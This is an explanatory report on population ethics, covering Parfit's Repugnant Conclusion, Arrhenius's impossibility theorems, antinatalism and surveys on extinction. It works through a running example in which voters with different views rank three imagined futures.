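# Population ethics and conflicting preferences about the future of humanity

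## The question and a small example

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. Much of its modern form goes back to the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Its questions come up whenever a decision changes who will exist. Hilary Greaves, in *Population axiology*, lists some ordinary ones, such as whether to have another child, how to divide life-saving resources between the young (who may still have children) and the old, and how much to spend on keeping climate change from shrinking the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, add two much larger issues, the risk of human extinction and whether humanity should eventually spread beyond the Earth, where a far bigger population could live.

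People have strong, differing preferences on the larger questions. Some want as many good lives as possible. Some would rather have a smaller humanity that is better off, and some would accept no further people if that were necessary to end severe suffering. Others care most that their descendants remain human. Would people still disagree if they all had the facts and the time to think them through? And when large parts of a population hold such preferences, can anyone combine them into one judgement of which futures are good?

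### Why the future is a special case

Most collective decisions affect a fixed group of people. When a town votes on a bridge, the same residents will live there whichever way the vote goes, and each can say whether the bridge makes life better or worse. Decisions about the long-term future can affect which people will exist at all.

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, traced this to the fact that each person grows from a particular egg and sperm cell. If the parents had conceived a month earlier or later, they would have had a different child. Social and economic policies affect whom people marry and when they conceive, and these effects spread over time. After a century or two, Parfit thought, nobody living in a community would have existed under the alternative policy. He asked his readers whether they would exist if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

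Parfit sorted choices by these effects. A Same People Choice changes neither who will live nor how many people will live. A Same Number Choice changes who will live but not how many. A Different Number Choice changes both, and any choice about the long-term size of humanity is of this kind. In his last paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), Parfit still thought that Different Number Choices raise the hardest questions.

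In one of Parfit's cases, a community can deplete its resources or conserve them. If it depletes them, people live slightly better for two centuries, but then the quality of life is much lower for many centuries than it would have been under conservation. The later people still have lives worth living, and they exist only because of depletion, since conservation would have led to different people being born. So the policy leaves none of them worse off. Parfit still believed that depletion was a bad choice, and if he was right, it must be bad for some reason other than being worse for any particular person.

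Combining preferences is difficult because the set of people who have them depends on the option chosen. In the forum essay *Population ethics without axiology*, Lukas Gloor observes that both the number and the kinds of interests vary with the choice. The two standpoints to combine are what existing people want from the future and what possible people would want from those who might create them. Gloor holds that every way of merging the two requires a subjective judgement call. To consult possible people, he imagines that they have come to exist and asks how they would compare their lives with never having existed, a method he grants is very subjective. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, Tännsjö takes it as given that future people cannot take part in present decisions, but he denies that democratic theory has to change as a result. The voters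 are people alive now, and most of those with a stake in the result will exist only if the vote goes a certain way.

### Welfare and the ranking of outcomes

Welfare means how well a life goes for the person living it. On the usual scale, a life above zero is worth living and a life below zero is not. Exact figures are a convenience. Parfit assumed that comparisons between different people's quality of life are rough even in principle.

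An axiology is a ranking of outcomes as better or worse overall. It is only one part of a morality, since somebody can think an outcome better and still deny that anyone may bring it about, for instance because doing so would violate rights. As Greaves explains, population axiologies rank entire histories, from the remote past to the remote future, and nearly all the literature describes a history by who lives in it and how much welfare they have. Everything else is held constant, including shared culture and whether people get what they deserve. This is a limitation for some disputes about the future, because a person who wants humanity to keep a religion or its present biology may care about the very things held constant.

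The main theories of which outcomes are better disagree even in small cases. The online textbook chapter *Population Ethics* compares world A, with 100 people at welfare 10, and world B, with 200 people at welfare 5. The total view ranks outcomes by their sum of welfare, so A and B tie at 1,000. A is better on the average view, which ranks outcomes by welfare per person, because its average is 10 and B's is 5.

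On a critical-level view, a new life adds value only by the amount its welfare exceeds a fixed positive level. The philosopher Elliott Thornley calculates the value of an outcome by subtracting that level from each person's welfare and adding up the results. With a level of 3, world A scores 700 and world B scores 400. A person at welfare 2 would then have a life worth living, but adding that life would make the outcome worse.

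A person-affecting view holds instead that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized the idea in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." If A and B contain entirely different people, none of whom will exist anyway, and the choice affects nobody else, such a view gives no reason to call either world better.

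Suffering-focused views prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness. They vary in how much priority they give it, and in the strict form only suffering counts. One commenter on the forum post *The problem with person-affecting views* defends something very close to the strict form, doubting that positive welfare exists. The commenter compares suffering to dust and happiness to a vacuum cleaner, arguing that once the floor is clean, five more minutes of vacuuming achieve no more than one.

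All these views have implications that many people find hard to accept, and a series of theorems shows that no axiology can satisfy every principle that looks compelling at first.

### Two questions under one name

Some writers on internet forums about AI use "population ethics" for a different problem, that of combining the values of a whole population into one standard. They assume that researchers have already found a way to work out what a single person values. Philosophers and economists would class this problem as part of social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. The forum post *Combining individual preference utility functions* addresses it by proposing to merge everyone's preferences into a single function for all of humanity. A companion piece, *Synthesising divergent preferences*, deals with conflicting preferences within one person, and its worked example is population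 ethics in the philosophers' sense.

The two problems arise together when somebody wants to combine the values of people who disagree about population ethics itself. Greaves and Ord's paper is about one person who is unsure which axiology is right, but they remark in a footnote that the same approach could serve a group whose members disagree. This report is about that case, and it uses "population ethics" in the philosophers' sense throughout.

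An external preference is about other people's lives or the world at large, rather than one's own life. Wanting humanity to last a million years is an external preference, while wanting to be healthy is a preference about oneself. The two kinds can be hard to separate. *Combining individual preference utility functions* gives the example of status, where a wish to rise is hard to tell from a wish that others fall. Preferences about the distant future are nearly all external, because hardly anyone who holds them expects to be alive then.

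An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice. Majority voting is the best-known rule. The result counts as a coherent judgement if it is a ranking that compares every pair of futures and contains no cycles. A cycle puts one future above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first, so none of the three ranks above both of the others.

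Some rules also use the strength of preferences. These rules need normalisation, which rescales different people's preferences so that their strengths can be compared and added. Greaves and Ord show why with two populations, one of 4 people at an average welfare of 50 and one of 16 people at an average of 25. The average view favours the smaller population by 25 points, and the total view favours the larger by 200 (400 against 200). If the two views have equal weight and we add their points, the larger population wins. But the size of a point on the average view is arbitrary. If we multiply that view's points by a million, the smaller population wins, although both views still rank the populations as before.

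### Small, Vast and None

Three imaginary futures are enough to test proposals on.

- Small contains 9.9 billion people at welfare +90 and 0.1 billion at -90.
- Vast contains 10 trillion people at +1 and 10 million at -90.
- None contains no future people.

People already alive do equally well in all three futures, so the figures omit their welfare. Of the voters choosing between these futures, 40 per cent hold the total view, 35 per cent hold a critical-level view with the level at 10, and 25 per cent hold the strict suffering-focused view. These percentages, like the futures, are imaginary and are not estimates of how common the views are.

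In billions of welfare units, the happy people in Small contribute 9.9 × 90 = 891 and the unhappy ones take away 0.1 × 90 = 9, which leaves 882. In Vast, the happy people contribute 10,000 × 1 = 10,000 and the unhappy ones take away 0.01 × 90 = 0.9, which leaves 9,999.1. The critical-level voters subtract another 10 units for every person, which lowers Small's total by 100, because it has 10 billion people, and Vast's by 100,000.1. The suffering-focused voters count only the people whose welfare is below zero.

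| View | Share of voters | Small | Vast | None | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 40% | 882 | 9,999.1 | 0 | Vast, Small, None |
| Critical-level (level 10) | 35% | 782 | -90,001 | 0 | Small, None, Vast |
| Strict suffering-focused | 25% | -9 | -0.9 | 0 | None, Vast, Small |

Every future comes first for one group and last for another. The groups differ most over Vast because they value a life at +1 differently. The total-view voters count 10 trillion such lives as an enormous good, while the critical-level voters count each one as a loss of 9. Any critical level from 1 to 88 would give the same order. The suffering-focused voters count those lives as neither good nor bad, and they rank Vast above Small only because it has a tenth as many people in misery.

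No voter in the example holds the average view or the person-affecting view. On the average view, counting only future people, Small would score 88.2 and Vast just under 1, while None would have no average. The people of Small and Vast exist only if somebody chooses those futures, so on a person-affecting view none of the three is better or worse than another. People can therefore vote for None for quite different reasons. Parfit imagined a generation that discovers how to live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children. They choose to do so, and human history ends after them. Some pessimists would see nothing bad in this because they think it wrong to inflict life's suffering on anyone else. Some optimists, who believe most lives are worth living, would also see nothing bad in it because nobody would be left for whom the ending was worse. Parfit disagreed with both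 and thought the loss would probably be very great.

The three groups of voters disagree only about what makes a future good. Each group's ranking covers all three futures and contains no cycle. All the voters accept exactly the same description of the futures, and none has made a factual error.

Real disagreements are messier, and it helps to keep three questions apart when looking at them.

*Do people disagree?* This is a question for surveys and experiments. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2024) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants on how people aggregate welfare across individuals, including whether they weigh happiness and suffering symmetrically.

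*Would they still disagree after reflection?* The evidence has to be indirect, because the question is about extrapolated preferences, meaning what a person would want with full information, better reasoning and time to reflect. Unlike the voters in the example, real voters get facts wrong, and some of their disagreements might disappear if they had the facts right. How many would disappear matters a lot. For example, under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, a powerful AI would act on what humanity's extrapolated preferences agree on, so it could do only as much as that agreement allows.

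*Can the disagreement be combined into a coherent judgement?* This depends on the aggregation rule, and some rules give a coherent ranking even when voters disagree. For example, a rule that always adopted the ranking of the largest group would put Vast first, Small second and None last, although 60 per cent of the voters prefer at least one other future to Vast.

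## How many people there should be, and how well off

The voters' dispute over Vast is about trading quality of life for a larger population. On the total view, enough extra people can make up for any fall in welfare, as long as the resulting lives are worth living. Parfit stated the extreme case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). For any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, he wrote, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (2021), Gustaf Arrhenius writes that most philosophers seem to find it unacceptable too, and that Henry Sidgwick had noticed the implication in 1874.

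Parfit described more than one kind of life that is barely worth living. In the drab version, nothing bad happens, but people have little to enjoy beyond muzak and potatoes. In the "roller-coaster" version, people have all the best things in life, but also so much suffering that the good only just outweighs the bad.

### The mere addition argument

Parfit's mere addition argument reaches the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming the total view, so giving up that view is not enough to avoid it. In population A, everyone does very well. A+ has the same people, equally well off, plus a second group whose lives are less good but still worth living. Adding them harms nobody, so A+ seems no worse than A. Population B is the same size as A+, and everyone in it has the same welfare, which is lower than in A but higher than the average in A+. B seems better than A+, since it has more total welfare,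 distributed equally. So B is better than A. Repeating these steps eventually leads to Z, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, the argument works only if all populations are comparable. Otherwise A+ might be "no worse" than A only because the two can't be compared, and then B could be better than A+ without being better than A. Parfit himself came to doubt the first step in some cases. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) quotes Parfit's remark that most people find it easy to believe A+ is worse than A when the added lives are only just worth living.

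A version in which the original people also gain is harder to resist. It needs three populations.

| Population | Who lives in it | Total welfare (billions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 billion people at 90 | 900 | 90 |
| Q | The same 10 billion at 91, and 990 billion more at 1 | 1,900 | 1.9 |
| R | 1,000 billion people at 2 | 2,000 | 2 |

Q is better than P, because everyone in P gains a point of welfare and the added people have lives worth living. Arrhenius calls the principle behind this step Dominance Addition. R is better than Q, because it has the same number of people, an equal distribution of welfare, and higher total and average welfare. By transitivity, R is better than P, even though everyone has a welfare level of 2 in R and 90 in P.

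The proof also works with other figures. If the original people are at welfare level 90, however many there are, it works whenever there are more than 89 new people for each of them. Higher starting levels only require more new people.

### What each view gives up

Anyone who thinks P is better than R has to deny that Q is better than P, deny that R is better than Q, or reject transitivity. The three populations rank as follows under the views from the running example and the average view.

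| View | P | Q | R | Order, best first | Step rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 900 | 1,900 | 2,000 | R, Q, P | None |
| Average | 90 | 1.9 | 2 | P, R, Q | Q is better than P |
| Critical-level (level 10) | 800 | -8,100 | -8,000 | P, R, Q | Q is better than P |
| Strict suffering-focused | 0 | 0 | 0 | All equal | Q is better than P; R is better than Q |

The average and critical-level views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by counting the 990 billion extra lives as a loss. They therefore imply what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than to add people whose lives are. Suppose somebody must add either 990 billion people at +1 or one billion people at -90 to P, without affecting anyone already there. On both views, it is better to add the one billion. Adding them would lower the average from 90 to about 74,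 whereas adding the 990 billion would lower it to 1.89. On the critical-level view, adding the one billion subtracts 100 billion units of value, compared with 8,910 billion for the larger group.

Each view also has its own problems. In a case of Parfit's, tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing, but promise that any children will suffer slightly less than their parents. On the average view, having the children would be an improvement because it would raise the average. The critical-level view has a problem even when the populations share no members. With the critical level set at 10, a world of 100 billion miserable people, all at -90, scores -10,000 billion and so ranks above a world of 10 trillion people all at +1, which scores -90,000 billion.

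Some economists and philosophers have looked for a compromise between totals and averages. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng multiplies average welfare by a factor that grows with the population but levels off. His rule behaves like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones, so it also implies that Q is not better than P. Arrhenius shows that it leads to the Sadistic Conclusion even with very few people. If we start with one person at 100, and each further person adds 0.9 times as much to the factor as the one before, then adding two people at +1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at -1 gives about 94.

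Theodore Sider devised a rule that ranks Q above P but does not rank R above Q. It counts the best-off person's welfare in full, multiplies the next person's by a fraction, the next person's by the square of that fraction, and so on. (It treats people below zero similarly, starting from the worst off.) With a fraction of one half, P scores 180, Q scores 182 and R scores 4. The rule strongly favours the best off. Two people at 50 each score 75, while one at 58 and one at 40 score 78, even though the second pair has less total welfare and shares it unequally. For this reason, Sider did not endorse the rule.

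A person-affecting view can accept both steps and reject transitivity. Suppose it compares any two outcomes by the welfare of the people who exist in both. Suppose also that Q and R contain the same people, including everyone in P. Then Q is better than P because the original people gain, and R is better than Q because the gains (990 billion points) exceed the losses (890 billion). But P is better than R because P's people would fall from 90 to 2. These judgements form a cycle, so this version of the view cannot coherently rank the three outcomes.

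The strict suffering-focused view avoids this problem because nobody in P, Q or R is below zero. For the same reason, it implies that ten billion people at 90 and the same ten billion people at 2 are equally good outcomes.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

Each attempt so far to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion has led to another conclusion that looks wrong. This may only mean that nobody has found the right theory yet. But in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) offers a proof that no theory can satisfy five conditions, each weaker and harder to deny than the principles used above. The conditions are roughly as follows:

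- *Egalitarian Dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- *General Non-Extreme Priority.* A slight gain for one person does not outweigh the loss if enough other people end up with lives barely worth living instead of excellent ones.
- *Non-Elitism.* A slight loss for one of the best-off people can be worth it if enough much worse-off people rise to the same level as that person.
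- *Weak Non-Sadism.* There is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of people with lives worth living would be at least as good as adding those bad lives.
- *Weak Quality Addition.* There is some number of terrible lives, and some number of excellent ones, such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

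The proof builds a cycle of five populations, each at least as good as the next. Levels 1, 2 and 3 are the lowest levels at which life is worth living.

| | Population | Why it is at least as good as the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A group with excellent lives and a group with bad lives | General Non-Extreme Priority, applied many times |
| 2 | Some of the excellent lives, with everyone else at level 3 | Weak Quality Addition, combined with General Non-Extreme Priority |
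| 3 | A vast population, all at level 3 | Egalitarian Dominance, which makes it strictly better |
| 4 | An equally vast population at levels 1 and 2 | Non-Elitism, applied many times |
| 5 | All the excellent lives from population 1, and a vast number at level 1 | Weak Non-Sadism, which leads back to population 1 |

Since population 3 is strictly better than population 4, following the comparisons around the loop would make population 1 better than itself. So at least one condition must be rejected. The total view violates Weak Quality Addition, because enough lives at +1 outweigh anything. The average and critical-level views violate Weak Non-Sadism. The strict suffering-focused view violates Egalitarian Dominance and General Non-Extreme Priority.

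Teruji Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* corrected an apparent gap in the proof. Elliott Thornley explains in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* that Weak Quality Addition must use the same number of terrible lives for every starting population, whereas Arrhenius had let the number vary. Thornley finds the corrected condition just as compelling.

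Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, would give up transitivity instead. Arrhenius replies that he can restate the theorems without transitivity, in terms of what people ought to choose, and that every available option is then forbidden.

### Conflict within one person

The proof matters for extrapolated preferences because a careful person may find all five conditions convincing without being mistaken about the world. Arrhenius stresses that the theorem holds even if we know everything we could wish to know about people's welfare and can compare it exactly between them. Better reasoning can show that the five beliefs contradict each other, so one must be false, but the proof does not identify which.

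Two people could therefore start with the same convictions, reason without error, and end up with different rankings because they gave up different conditions. One person's ranking might also change depending on which example they thought about last. Correcting errors might not leave each person with a single ranking, let alone one that everyone shares. Greaves and Ord conclude that any honest enquirer has to be uncertain about which axiology is right.

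One way to resist this, open to somebody who believes in moral facts, is to say that one of the conditions is false and that ideal reflection would find out which. That may be so, but then the agreement would come from a moral insight that full information and valid logic do not supply by themselves. Another is to deny having accepted all the conditions in the first place. An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, disputes that population ethics lacks satisfactory answers, and traces the disagreement to differences in people's judgements, intuitions and background ideas. It objects that most of Arrhenius's theorems assume that more happiness for some people can make up for suffering in others. Anyone who rejects that assumption may have a consistent ranking from the start, but will still disagree with everyone who accepts it.

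### Accepting the conclusion

Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer treat the impossibility results as arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. If every way of avoiding it is worse, they think, the conclusion is probably true and the feeling of repugnance is the thing to explain. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, summarize the explanations on offer:

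- People cannot grasp very large numbers, and they are bad at seeing how many small values add up.
- They may imagine themselves living in one of the populations, and so prefer the one where they would be better off.
- They may mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one. Some of the standard examples, such as a life of muzak and potatoes, may in fact describe lives not worth living.

The last of these seems the most serious, since we can rely on the welfare figures only as far as we can imagine the lives they describe. The point about large numbers is weaker than it looks, because we can divide every population in the proof by a billion. The choice is then between 10 people at 90 and 1,000 people at 2, which is the population of an ordinary village. If someone still prefers the 10 people, the size of the numbers doesn't explain why.

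Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion also does not avoid the theorem, because Weak Quality Addition is meant to rule out something worse, which Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On this conclusion, for any population with excellent lives, and any number of terrible lives, there is a better population made up of those terrible lives and enough lives barely worth living. For example, the total view ranks P below a population with 100 billion people at -90, ten times as many as live in P, and 10 trillion at +1, because total welfare is 1,000 billion there and 900 billion in P. Arrhenius notes that one could accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject this one by giving suffering more weight than happiness. But anyone who keeps Weak Quality Addition on those grounds has to give up one of the other four conditions.

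### Denying that the populations are precisely comparable

Parfit kept looking for a solution. In his late work, he argued that some comparisons are imprecise even when we know all the facts. Neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal, so Parfit called them imprecisely equal. This relation is not transitive. Einstein could be imprecisely equal to Mozart, and Mozart to the physicist Niels Bohr, while Einstein was greater than Bohr.

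Parfit first thought that differences in size made populations hard to compare precisely. After criticism from Arrhenius, he traced the imprecision to conflicts between values, such as the quality of the best things in life and the amount of welfare. On this view, R has more welfare than Q and distributes it equally, but nobody in R has any of the best things in life, so the two are imprecisely equal and R is not better than Q. P can then be better than R without contradiction.

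This is plausible when the best-off people fall from 91 to 2. Arrhenius replies by taking smaller steps. In one of Parfit's own cases, the best-off fall only from 101 to 99 while the others rise from 95 to 99. Parfit admitted that such a small loss hardly seems enough to stop the equal population from being better, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe. Arrhenius objects that the values may not conflict here. The worse-off people could gain more of the best things in life than the better-off people lose, or everyone could keep the same good things and share the pains more equally.

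Arrhenius also argues that Parfit's solution covers too little. It works best against the drab version of Z, because in the roller-coaster version people still have all the best things in life. Suppose that a roller-coaster Z is better than A despite imprecision. There could be a drab Z of the same size in which everyone is equally well off and slightly better off than anyone in the roller-coaster Z. By Egalitarian Dominance, this drab Z is better than the roller-coaster Z, and therefore better than A.

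Critical-range theories allow incomparability in another way, by replacing the single critical level with a range. Adding a life within the range makes an outcome neither better nor worse. With a range from 0 to 10, R scores higher than P at the bottom of the range (2,000 to 900) and lower at the top (-8,000 to 800), so neither is better. As the textbook chapter *Population Ethics* explains, such a theory can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions, but it cannot imply that P is better, which is the judgement many people wanted.

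Incomparability was once a more promising way to avoid the impossibility theorems. Arrhenius's theorem of 2000 assumed a ranking that compares every pair of populations, and he conceded that the proof fails without this assumption. The 2011 theorem drops it. With the range from 0 to 10, adding enough people at +1 is incomparable to adding a fixed number of bad lives. This violates Weak Non-Sadism, which requires the first addition to be at least as good as the second.

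Thomas and the philosopher Erik Carlson found another gap in Arrhenius's theorems, which assume that a finite series of slight changes can lead from any level of welfare to any other. Roger Crisp's story of Haydn and the oyster gives a reason to doubt this. A soul can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the mildly pleasant life of an oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes. Each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, but many people think that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

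One can build a theory on this intuition by giving every life two scores, one for higher goods such as love and autonomy and one for lower goods such as mild pleasure. The population with more of the higher goods is better, and lower goods only break ties. Thornley confirms that this view satisfies all five of Arrhenius's conditions, but he argues that it fails once we consider risk. Even if no series of slight losses leads from Haydn's life to the oyster's, a person can face a slightly higher chance of the worse life. Thornley rewrites the conditions so that enough benefit to other people can make up for a slightly higher risk to one person, and he proves that the new conditions are incompatible too. He adds that every real choice that affects population involves some risk of this kind.

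### The 2021 joint statement

By 2021 some researchers thought the field had spent too long on the Repugnant Conclusion. Zuber and 28 co-authors, including economists and philosophers with rival views, signed a short statement claiming that a theory may be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They added that many plausible principles imply it, but that this is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. They also claimed that a theory's other properties matter and may prove decisive. They took no position on whether the Repugnant Conclusion is true or whether avoiding it is desirable. Ng signed, although his own rule avoids it, and so did Tännsjö, who accepts it.

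They also disagreed about their reasons. Some thought that nobody can define a life worth living clearly enough for the conclusion to mean anything. Another argument is that nearly every theory has repugnant implications when people are added to an existing population. Suppose 1,000 billion people have already lived at -90. Adding the people of P would raise the average to about -88, and adding the people of R would raise it to -44. On the average view, adding R is therefore better, even though P is far better than R when each is the whole population.

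Some commenters criticized the statement in the forum thread *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for...* (2021). One agreed with every claim in it but thought it odd to publish something so close to a petition. Another complained of an appeal to authority. Dean Spears, one of the signatories, answered that the statement takes a substantive position in population ethics and that joint statements about method are common in other fields. The 29 specialists who signed it agreed that a theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but they left open which theory is right.

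A different reply is that the problem matters less in practice than in theory. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, argue that policymakers can proceed with confidence before philosophers have solved it. The Repugnant Conclusion requires populations of unlimited size, and Zuber and colleagues note that the rival theories may agree about every choice anyone could actually face. That hope is reasonable for many present-day policies, but less reasonable for a decision about whether to settle space, which could resemble the choice between Small and Vast.

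## Whether humanity should continue, and whose preferences count

Humanity continues in both Small and Vast, but a quarter of the voters in the running example would prefer None, in which it ends. The people already alive do equally well in all three futures, so the dispute over None is only about whether it matters that nobody lives after them.

### Reasons to want a future, or not to

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild civilization, while extinction would also prevent every later life. He expected most people to disagree. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10 quadrillion people could still live lives of normal length,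 more than a million for each person alive today. On the total view, losing that many lives would outweigh almost anything that could happen to the present generation, provided that they would be good on balance.

Some people want humanity to last for reasons that don't depend on the number of future lives. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, explains that some philosophers think humanity is worth conserving because it is a valuable thing that already exists. People who want to save an old cathedral need not want more cathedrals. Similarly, someone could prefer both Small and Vast to None without caring which of the two comes about.

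Narveson's person-affecting view, which is neutral about making happy people, gives less support to either future. On this view, extinction is bad only insofar as it harms people who exist anyway, for instance by killing them or making their life's work pointless. But the view seems to permit having a child who is certain to suffer terribly, since that child would not otherwise have existed.

Most people think it would be wrong to have a child whose life would be miserable, because the child would suffer. Far fewer think that anyone is obliged to have a child because the child would be happy. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. It is difficult to explain why misery should count against creating a life if happiness doesn't count in favour of it.

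The philosopher Johann Frick explains the procreation asymmetry by rejecting the idea that we should produce as much welfare as possible. That idea leaves no deep difference between making people happier and making more happy people. In Frick's view, "Human wellbeing matters because people matter – not vice versa." Our reasons to give people good lives are therefore conditional on their existing, much as our reasons to keep promises are conditional on our having made them. Someone who can't keep a promise has a reason not to make it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them. Likewise, we have a reason not to create people whose lives will be bad, but no reason to create people merely because their lives will be good.

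The asymmetry seems to imply that None is better than Small. Small contains 100 million people at -90. If their misery counts against Small, and the happiness of the other 9.9 billion doesn't count in its favour, None is better. The same goes for any realistic future, since every large population will include some terrible lives. Mogensen denies that the asymmetry supports antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. The argument for None assumes that happy lives weigh exactly zero. But adding them could instead make an outcome incomparable with the original, as in the critical-range theories, and then adding happy and miserable people together might also leave the two incomparable. In that case, the asymmetry would not imply that either None or Small is better than the other.

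David Benatar, the best-known antinatalist, relies on a different asymmetry. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who is deprived of it. Never existing therefore has the advantage of avoiding pain, and it has no disadvantage, because nobody misses the pleasure. On this view, coming into existence harms everyone whose life contains any pain, however happy they are otherwise. Benatar concludes that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people". He doesn't think that people who already exist should die, because a life that was not worth starting may still be worth continuing.

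To defend the claim about pleasure, Benatar compares two people. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly. Healthy never falls ill and lacks the ability to recover quickly. The ability is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it. Critics reply that quick recovery is useful only to people who get ill, whereas pleasure is good in itself, so a life without it may lack something even if nobody notices.

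Benatar's reasoning also shows a limit of the example's welfare figures, which are net of any pain within a life. The suffering-focused voters prefer Vast to Small, but somebody who counted every pain, including those in happy lives, might well find more to object to in Vast's population of 10 trillion.

### What surveys have found

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's comparison to members of the public in Britain and the United States and to Oxford students, about 2,500 people in all. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called human extinction bad. The same people were lukewarm about one of the main philosophical reasons for thinking so, that the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, with an average answer of 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. They judged extinction to be worse the better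 they expected the future to be.

In the main experiments, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference between the first and second outcomes was greater than the difference between the second and third. Those who said the second difference was greater counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

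Other participants, chosen at random, saw one of four changed versions. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and the fourth added a statement that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

| Version | British sample (1,251 people) | US sample (855) | Oxford students (196) |
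|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share of those giving the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.*

Every change raised the share significantly, except sterility in the US sample, where the increase was just short of statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term. They suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought carefully, noting that participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

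That is limited evidence that reflection would reduce the disagreement. The reminder is the change that most resembles reflection, and with it the British sample was evenly split. The promise of a very good future had a larger effect, but it changed the facts of the case by removing most of the suffering that leads some people to prefer None. The sterility version is closest to None because nobody dies, but even in that version, fewer than half of the participants in either country found extinction uniquely bad.

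The researchers also surveyed 71 people who considered reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) the most important cause. Of those who saw the version without a prompt and gave the expected ranking, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad. People in this group have presumably thought about the subject more than most, but those who already cared about the long-term future are more likely to take up this cause.

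In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) asked 2,147 participants in the United States and China, across five studies, how much priority preventing extinction should have. Participants thought prevention deserved far more resources than it gets, but saw it as one of several important issues. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and thought it would have to be around 30 per cent before prevention became the very highest priority. Anyone who reasons from 10 quadrillion future lives would set that threshold much lower. Giving participants reasons did little to change their judgements about relative importance.

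The two sets of results are compatible, since how bad an imaginary catastrophe would be is a different question from how much priority to give to preventing it. Neither team could test what people would think with full information and years to reflect. But Coleman and colleagues found resistance to argument, which suggests that explaining the stakes better would not be enough to produce agreement.

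### Existing people and possible people

The people who would live in Small or Vast had no say in these surveys. Gloor's essay, which treats existing and possible people as two separate standpoints, is partly about what it would mean to give possible people a say. He distinguishes minimal morality, which he sums up as "don't be a jerk", from the more ambitious aim of doing the most altruistic thing possible. Minimal morality requires respect for other people's goals, and what it implies is fairly clear when everyone affected already exists, but much less clear when the decision determines who will exist.

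Gloor imagines possible people addressing their creators in a courtroom. They can make complaints, which even a creator with no particular wish to help them could not fairly ignore. They could complain that the creator made someone who regrets being born, or someone whose interests are only partly fulfilled when better circumstances were easy to provide. Possible people can also make appeals to creators who already want to benefit them, and these appeals conflict. One person asks for the best chance of coming into existence with a good life, and accepts some risk of a bad one. Another wants the smallest possible chance of a bad life, and would not be grateful for a good one.

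Suppose both consider Small without knowing which life in it would be theirs. Each has a 99 per cent chance of +90 and a 1 per cent chance of -90. One asks for Small and the other for None, and neither has made a mistake about the odds. Gloor thinks no neutral fact settles which of them to listen to. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible can grant the appeal for existence, which leads to something like the total view, or the appeal against risk, which leads to antinatalism. He thinks it is equally defensible to concentrate on helping people who exist anyway and merely avoid giving new people grounds for complaint. This is a person-affecting view, not a claim about what would be best for possible people.

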